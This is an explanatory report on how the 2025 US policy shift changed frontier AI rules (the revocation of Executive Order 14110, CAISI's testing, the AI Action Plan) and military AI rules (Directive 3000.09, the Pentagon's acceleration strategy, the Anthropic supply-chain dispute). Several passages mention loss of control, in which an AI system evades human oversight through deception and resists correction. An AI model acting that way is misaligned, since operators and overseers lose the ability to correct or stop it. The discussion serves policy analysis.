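# How the 2025 change in US policy affected military AI governance and frontier AI governance

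## What rules for military and frontier AI were in place before January 2025?

US policy on artificial intelligence changed on 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency and revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's main order on AI safety. The Trump administration later published an AI Action Plan centered on winning a race, sped up military adoption of AI and voted against international texts that the United States had earlier supported. This 2025 shift affected two separate efforts. The military agenda is the effort to limit or regulate AI in weapons, targeting and command. The frontier agenda is the effort to regulate how companies develop, test and release frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

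The people behind the two agendas mostly have different concerns. Weapons campaigners are most concerned with civilians, accountability and machines that decide whom to kill. Advocates of frontier AI rules focus more on misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

Some people who worry about loss of control work on both military and frontier AI governance. A system that escapes its operators' control can do more damage if it already has weapons or a place in the chain of command, and rivalry between armed forces gives each side a reason to remove humans from decisions they would slow down. A rule that soldiers must be able to switch a weapon off is also a small working example of what these people want for AI in general. The objection is that most autonomous weapons are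 narrow machines. A missile-defense gun can cause a terrible accident by firing at the wrong aircraft, but it has no plans of its own and does not resist correction, so a treaty on such weapons might do nothing to prevent loss of control.

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) planned for the possibility that shared, multi-purpose systems would take over many jobs that separate tools had done. The more armed forces replace purpose-built software with the general models that companies sell to everyone else, the more the rules for frontier models also apply to military AI.

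### Frontier AI: compulsory reports, voluntary tests

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ranges over labor, privacy and civil rights, but section 4.2 mattered most for frontier AI. There Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The term covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that perform very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

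- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for software flaws
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

Federal policy already included loss of control in 2023, but only as one example in a definition. The definition still applied if a company added safeguards for its users.

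It is hard to know what a model can do before training it, and the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability until the Commerce Department could define something better. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster's theoretical maximum reached 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach the main model threshold, though real clusters run below their theoretical peak and would take longer.

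Companies had to report their training plans, their physical and digital security, who held the model's weights (the trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication, among other things. Section 4.2 required disclosure but did not give the government the power to delay or stop a release.

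Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for legal authority. This 1950 law gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, so he did not need a vote in Congress. But because the duty rested on his instruction about how to use those powers, a successor could withdraw or reissue that instruction without changing the Act.

The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST, was responsible for testing (it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025). Biden's 2024 memorandum made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers and told it to seek early tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests were to cover offensive hacking, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behavior, and the capacity to automate the development of other models with such abilities. They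 depended on the companies' cooperation. The institute had 180 days, until April 2025, three months into the next administration.

### Military AI: reviews, guidelines and nine prohibitions

The oldest of the military rules is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The version in force at the start of 2025 is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is looser than requiring human approval of every shot, because an officer may exercise that judgment when deciding to launch, before the weapon has found a target. The Congressional Research Service's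 *Defense Primer* (2025) corrected "a number of news reports" by stating that US policy did not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive's main control is a pair of reviews by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The first panel checks, among other things, that the design keeps engagements within the time and area the commander intended, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The second panel looks for demonstrated results, including proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways.

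Semi-autonomous weapons, including some "fire and forget" missiles that home in on their targets after launch, are exempt from the reviews. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or drones against incoming objects. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

It is hard to tell how much the review process restrained anyone before 2025. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, judged that the 2023 text revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it. In 2019 congressional researchers knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review, and when Human Rights Watch and other groups met defense officials in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual systems. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the reviews had deterred risky projects,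 nobody had proposed any, or developers had designed projects to fit the exemptions.

The United States then offered much the same approach to other countries. It launched the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) at a summit in The Hague on 16 February, and by November the text contained ten measures. Endorsing states should, for instance, conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, train operators not to over-trust the systems, test systems throughout their life, and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the declaration, and Jenks explained it paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They traced the paragraph on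 bias to the Pentagon's own AI principles and gave Directive 3000.09's senior reviews as a model for the paragraph on oversight. They also said that the declaration adds no obligations under international law.

Endorsing the declaration therefore required little of the United States. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) counted 47 later that month, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 by March. Austria agreed to help chair the follow-up work while also leading the push at the United Nations for tougher rules, so at least one government saw guidelines and a treaty as compatible.

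The last of these rules came on 24 October 2024 with Biden's memorandum. The prohibited uses often mentioned in accounts of the memorandum are listed in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Most of the nine prohibitions protect civil rights. For example, agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. Two directly concern the use of force. Agencies may not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also may not remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

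The nuclear entry comes closest to a firm red line in any of these documents. For AI in other weapons, the framework only refers back to Directive 3000.09. The framework also covers a wider class of "high-impact" uses, for which agencies must assess risks, test in realistic conditions and keep a human accountable. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices for up to a year and renew the waiver, but the waiver clause does not cover the nine prohibitions. Agencies also had 180 days to comply with these practices, so the Biden administration left office before they became due.

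### The treaty Washington did not want

The United States opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons under Biden as well, and none of this was a step toward one. The main forum for such a treaty has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. In December 2021, a US official in Geneva rejected a "legally-binding instrument" and proposed a non-binding code of conduct, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). Human Rights Watch (2021) reported little support for the idea. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that both Russia and the United States refused a binding agreement at that meeting.

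In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons that created new talks but no mandate to negotiate. Human Rights Watch (2024) blamed the lack of a mandate on a small number of states that "vigorously opposed" one. It named the United States first among them, although the country did not vote against the resolution itself.

American officials already resisted a weapons treaty before 2025. They held that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, that guidelines can cover far more of what armies do with AI than a treaty would, and that states should keep the ability to develop the technology for self-defense. They also thought that AI might help armed forces protect civilians. A critic can answer that guidelines leave each army to judge its own conduct.

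### What each kind of rule can withstand

The documents above differ in legal form, and the form largely settles what it takes to end them.

| Form | Who can block it | Whom it binds | How a new government ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order or presidential memorandum | Courts, if it exceeds the president's powers | Federal agencies; companies only where a statute gives the president that power | The president signs another one |
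| Department directive | The department's leaders | The department's own staff | The department reissues or cancels it |
| Statute | Either chamber of Congress, or the president by a veto that two-thirds of both chambers can override | Everyone it covers, with courts to enforce it | Congress passes another statute |
| Political declaration | Nobody; each state decides for itself | Nobody, legally | The government stops following it |
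| Treaty | In the CCW, any party; for US membership, just over a third of the Senate | The states that join | The government withdraws on the treaty's terms |

Almost all the US rules in place by January 2025 were in the weaker rows of the table. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2024) thought Congress was unlikely to enact requirements like those in the October framework before its session ended. Congress had passed legislation related to Directive 3000.09, but the two provisions described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* only require the Pentagon to provide information. It must tell the defense committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and must report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

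Legal form does not fully explain which rules lasted, though. The new president revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day. The Pentagon could have cancelled Directive 3000.09 on its own, yet the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still described the directive's requirements in the present tense fourteen months later. One plausible reason is that armed forces themselves want weapons that hit their intended targets.

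Every measure in either agenda can therefore be judged by who can block it, whether it is binding, and whether it survives a change of government. A measure that does well on one of these criteria often does worse on another. For example, supporters of a weapons treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the CCW, as other governments did to ban antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. The United States could not veto such a treaty, but would be bound by it only if it chose to join.

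The tests also help with a harder question, which is where extra effort does the most good. Tractability is how much progress added effort on a problem can be expected to bring. The usual formula, from the effective altruism movement (which tries to compare ways of doing good), is:

tractability = share of the problem solved (in %) / increase in resources (in %)

If 10% more money and staff would solve 1% of a problem, its tractability is 0.1. For a treaty or a law, nobody can precisely measure how much of the problem extra resources would solve, and political progress is rarely smooth. While one government intends to use its veto, more campaigning may achieve almost nothing, and then a change of mind in that government allows a great deal of progress at once. The effect of the 2025 shift on tractability also depends on the starting point. In 2024, frontier developers had a federal reporting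 duty that could be removed, whereas the US already did not support a treaty on autonomous weapons.

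## What did the revocation and the AI Action Plan remove, keep and add for frontier AI?

Trump undid Biden's frontier AI policy with two orders. On 20 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders, including Executive Order 14110. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179 to deal with what agencies had already done under Executive Order 14110. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to end a "dangerous executive order that hinders AI innovation", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

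In section 2 of Order 14179, Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Section 5 required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any action that might get in the way of the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The order names only two documents for revision, both of them memos on how federal agencies use AI (Federal Register, 2025). Order 14179 therefore began a review, while the immediate effects came from the revocation and a general freeze on new regulations, both of which Trump ordered on his first day.

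That same month *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rated the finished documents produced under Biden's order as fairly safe and the guidelines, programs and regulations as at risk.

| Biden-era measure | Position on 20 January 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department | In use | Trump revoked the instruction behind it |
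| Rule for quarterly reports from developers | Proposal only | The freeze stopped it |
| Rule for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models | Proposal only | The freeze stopped it |
| Two memos on federal agencies' own use of AI | In force | Trump ordered a revision within 60 days |
| NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI | Complete | It stayed available |
| National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data | Pilot under way | It carried on |
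| AI Safety Institute | At work under the Commerce Department's own powers | It carried on and became CAISI in June 2025 |

The two memos mattered less for frontier developers than for the government. King & Spalding's *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy* (2025) explained that the memos required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, follow minimum risk practices for AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and buy AI without tying themselves to one vendor. Sixteen leading AI companies had also made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but these had no legal force, so Trump had nothing to revoke.

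### Did companies ever report to the government?

Companies reported to the government under the Biden executive order at least once before it was revoked. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Days later, the White House announced that the reporting requirement was in use, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024). That October, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had notified the department of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters.

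The department treated such reports as confidential and did not name any company or model. The survey also covered plans, so outsiders cannot tell whether any report was about a model that had already passed 10^26 operations.

On 11 September, the bureau proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would make the survey recurring. Each quarter, a company would report what it had done in the past three months and what it planned for the next six. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), the rule would apply to any company that had begun or planned a training run above 10^26 operations. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to keep filing until it had sent seven reports without changes. Public comment closed on 11 October, and the Biden administration did not publish a final rule before it left office just over three months later.

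xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, within weeks of the revocation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that xAI used about 4.6 x 10^26 operations to train it, or 4.6 times the reporting threshold. If the quarterly rule had been in force, xAI would have had to report on the model every quarter. It may have reported its plans in 2024, when the duty still applied, but by the time of the release, reporting was voluntary.

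The duty might not have lasted anyway. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argued that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible shortages and production crises, and that Biden had no authority under it for parts of his order. Some Republicans in Congress made a similar complaint. The Commerce Department answered that it could collect information under the Act to study the industrial base. It said weapons makers and cybersecurity companies were starting to depend on AI models, so it needed to know which models were reliable and secure enough for them. It also wanted to learn whether it should "stimulate development" of such models. Officials therefore defended the Biden administration's main frontier AI rule partly as a way to strengthen the defense industry.

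The revocation also left the Commerce Department's survey authority in place. The department holds that authority through an older order, Executive Order 13603, so it could survey developers again for as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation because Biden's order had not created it. The Commerce Department had set it up under its own long-standing powers and announced it a day after the order. In its first year, the institute signed testing agreements with two leading developers and finished testing one new model before its release. It also ran a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other groups.

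When the department renamed the institute in June 2025, it dropped the word "safety" and narrowed the mission to security and competition. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), CAISI now describes its subject as "demonstrable risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The center says in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* that its task under the Action Plan is to help American developers protect themselves against security risks, including malicious hackers. It also gained a task the institute never had, testing Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points.

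In May 2026, NIST also took "safety" out of its AI consortium's name and gave the consortium six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out that NIST had never made public what the old consortium did, so it is hard to tell what was lost in the change.

Federal testing continued after the 2025 policy shift, and CAISI tests more than its predecessor did. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had renegotiated to fit its new orders. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations by its own count, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide, and some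 of the work can take place on classified systems. Nobody outside can check the tests on unreleased models.

The organization behind the tests is weak, though. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls the center "tiny" and puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April 2026 the department hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has filled in since. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

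In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. That autumn CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In October the administration planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff could now soften or bury findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. Both could be right, but while the center publishes nothing, outsiders would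 struggle to notice any softening.

A statute would make the center harder to rename, move or close. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center would still test by invitation only, unless Congress also gave it power to demand access.

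### What the Action Plan offered

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. Its three pillars are faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most of the plan's recommendations concern things like data center permits, electricity, job training and government purchasing, and it has chapters on military adoption and chip export controls. The full text of the pillars, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also contains four passages that people worried about frontier AI had reason to like.

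In the most important provision, the White House told CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It reasoned that because the United States leads in AI, dangers in American models show what adversaries will have later. LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that guarding against these risks "should be a bipartisan priority". However, the Action Plan's list of risks to test leaves out one item from Biden's order, the evasion of human control.

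Loss of control comes up indirectly, under research. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes its behavior hard to predict and limits its use where lives are at stake. It therefore recommended a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control systems, and resistance to attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* treats this proposal as central to the plan.

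The White House proposed stricter biosecurity rules than those it had inherited. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. A 2024 framework requires federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that attest to doing these checks. The Action Plan calls for enforcement instead of attestation, and for a way for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers.

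The last of the four passages, on incident response, calls for federal agencies to add AI failures to their plans for handling cyberattacks and to set up a center where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the AI policy think tank IAPS, looked forward to seeing it built.

All four passages are instructions to agencies, and none puts a duty on AI developers. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* pointed out that CAISI has no power to issue regulations. The closest the White House came to imposing such a duty was saying that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

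Safety advocates found more to object to in the first pillar. In it, the White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and to steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It also ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past cases, aimed at dropping orders that weighed too heavily on AI companies. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it is one of the few federal bodies that can already punish a developer for false claims about safety. The White House also told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

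The White House also wanted more open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. It had good reasons, since startups and universities can build on such models without depending on a supplier, and offices with sensitive data can run them in-house. But open weights also make safety harder, because a developer cannot take back a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. The White House left the decision to release a model to its developer.

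### What agencies had done by late 2026

The most thorough check so far, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), counted 103 recommendations and looked for public evidence on each as of 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed 7, partly carried out 54 and was still working on 9. It could not verify any progress on the other 33.

The auditors used a generous standard for "completed", counting a recommendation once an agency had produced the relevant administrative output, such as guidance or a program. They acknowledged that departments did best where they could comply by issuing a document, and worse where something had to be built, funded or agreed with others. On infrastructure, for instance, the auditors found selected sites and open funding rounds but no completed data center that they could credit to the plan.

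Progress on the four safety passages was uneven, with the most on model testing and the least on biosecurity. CAISI, with Britain's AI Security Institute, published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary one of Kimi K3, also Chinese. The auditors saw no public sign of how agencies used the findings, and the center then went quiet. On biosecurity, the 2024 framework still applied more than a year after the Action Plan, no government-wide replacement with enforcement had appeared, and suppliers had no new channel for sharing warnings. Some of this work may be secret. The Wilson Center's account of the year gives no example of progress on interpretability or incident response.

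Officials also departed from the AI Action Plan in response to events. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft chip export rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" without giving a reason, according to Business Today's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026). In June Trump signed an order for voluntary government review of frontier models in the 30 days before release, though Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* stressed that the order rules out mandatory licensing. In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged that the plan's emphasis on national security now looked prescient, but that the White House's response to security problems had "veered" from its published plan.

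### Would early rules have slowed the United States?

The administration's case is based on competition with China. The Action Plan's premise is that whichever country has the largest AI industry will set world standards and gain the economic and military benefits for decades. "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable," Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in the White House (2025) announcement. Complying with rules takes companies time and money, and officials who write rules while the technology is still changing may well write the wrong ones. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance gave a similar warning about excessive regulation.

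This argument was easier to make because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just shown that it could rival the best American models despite US limits on chip sales. If the US lead was short, even a small delay might end it.

It is less clear that Biden's order caused any delay, since it only required disclosure. In the Action Plan, the White House complained that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is a claim about future regulation. That worry is reasonable, since officials who receive reports on dangerous capabilities will eventually want to act on them. But it is an argument against licensing or mandatory testing, and does little to show that a survey and four reports a year would have held American companies back.

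Some of the information would also have helped the United States compete. Developers had to describe how they protected their model weights, and a rival that steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it. The White House also acknowledged that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense. An army gains little from a lead in systems it cannot trust. Officials could reply that voluntary cooperation with CAISI gets them the same information at less cost, but this works only as long as every leading developer chooses to cooperate.

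The industry did not see all federal oversight as an obstacle. Before the 2025 shift, more than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had asked Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law. But they were supporting voluntary testing and shared standards, which does not show that they would have welcomed compulsory reports. Large companies can also handle paperwork more easily than small ones. King & Spalding's lawyers saw a risk that states might respond to federal deregulation with their own rules, leaving companies with many sets of rules instead of one.

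Grok 3 is some evidence against the claim that the order slowed developers down. The model was well above the reporting threshold, and xAI released it so soon after the revocation that it must have done much of the work while the reporting duty still applied. Other developers may still have been more cautious, and investors may have held back because they feared stricter rules later.

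## How did faster military adoption change the room for safeguards?

The Pentagon was already trying to adopt AI quickly before Trump returned to office. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the department's January 2026 strategy was its third AI-acceleration strategy in four years. But after the 2025 policy change, the department's leaders began to treat tests, reviews and suppliers' own rules as obstacles.

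In the defense chapter of its AI Action Plan, the White House wanted the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively while keeping it secure and reliable. It told the Pentagon to build a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, list the work it could automate first, and arrange priority access to commercial computing power during a national emergency. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request was the first with a separate line for autonomy, at $13.4 billion. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil to offer commercial models to its 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

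### The January 2026 strategy

The main document is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. (Trump had given the Defense Department this second name in September 2025.) In it Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and set short deadlines:

- Each service, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects that would follow the department's seven lead projects.
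- Officials who refused a data request from the department's AI office had seven days to justify the refusal.
- The AI office had to arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release.
- Contracting officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

One of the lead projects, Agent Network, shows how far general models may go into military work. It develops AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. The quoted description leaves open whether an agent would choose targets or only pass information between the people who do.

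Hegseth listed testing, certification and contracting among the possible "blockers" of fast adoption. He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 are not set by statute, and he did not exempt them from this authority, so the board could waive them. Outsiders would probably not learn of such a waiver, because the department does not discuss reviews of individual weapons.

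Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The sentence comes in a paragraph about measuring speed, so he may have meant agreement between offices. It would be alarming if he meant "alignment" as AI researchers use it, for how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend.

There are serious reasons to move faster. Soldiers who face a new kind of drone cannot wait years for a defense against it, and the Pentagon's approval process suits ships better than software that companies replace every few months. Hegseth also wanted units to try systems early and report back within days, which is a kind of testing. But short trials mostly catch frequent faults. If a system picks the wrong target once in 10,000 attempts, a trial of 500 attempts has only about a 5% chance of revealing the fault. Slower tests are largely meant to find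 such faults before a war.

The push continued on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that Trump could create the command himself, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and its special buying powers may require legislation. According to Vincent, the project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

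### What happened to the checks?

Directive 3000.09 still applies, but a new version appears to be overdue. In June Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, and no new text seems to have become public by early December. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. The definitions determine which weapons need senior review, so a small change in wording could exempt many weapons while the reviews stayed in place.

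In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets but did not publish it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, because its passages on autonomy are about future systems. The Joint Staff said the revision took several years, so the 2025 policy change was not its only cause.

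In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated work elsewhere in the department. The office checks whether weapons work under combat conditions, and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. It covers all major weapons, so AI projects now compete with ships and missiles for fewer independent testers.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 on how the department applies its principles for responsible AI. Those principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. As KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) explains, GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects:

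- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to generalize from. Some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps. The staffing shortage is harder to excuse, because the division that teaches the principles had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Some of those posts may already have been empty before Trump returned.

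The department's work on civilian harm shows a similar gap between written policy and staffing. In early 2025 the department moved to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commanders avoid and learn from civilian deaths, although the law requires such a center. Yet the April 2026 targeting doctrine contains more on reducing civilian harm than the version it replaced.

Other reviews became faster. In autumn 2026 Hegseth issued guidance on weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described its aim as reforming historically lengthy approvals. The department's statement, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, generally limits legal reviews to 10 days once lawyers have the information they need.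 Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, which saves time if the earlier review was sound. Officials must give written reasons for refusing a request, which makes refusal more work than approval.

The Pentagon has also added some checks. Since 8 September 2026, a person has had to review and approve any AI-written change to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Overall, the department has kept most of its written standards but has fewer people to apply them.

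### Who sets the terms of use?

Suppliers' own rules were another possible safeguard, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how effective those rules could be. The two sides first worked together on good terms, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

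That autumn, while discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. It did not think Claude was reliable enough yet for the weapons uses it restricted, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

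On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to sabotage or other interference. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty for frontier developers, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

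Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside defense. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The department's argument does not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can remove the head of a software company. If each supplier could decide which lawful operations its product may support, commanders would have to plan around the policies of several firms, and those policies might change during a war. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes this case and adds that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology can be a risk without any intent to sabotage.

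Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. It claimed only that it could decline to sell Claude for two purposes. Companies commonly limit what they sell and for what use, and the department could respond by buying elsewhere. The case is harder when a supplier's product is much better than the alternatives, because a refusal then has some of the effect of a veto, even if the company does not want one.

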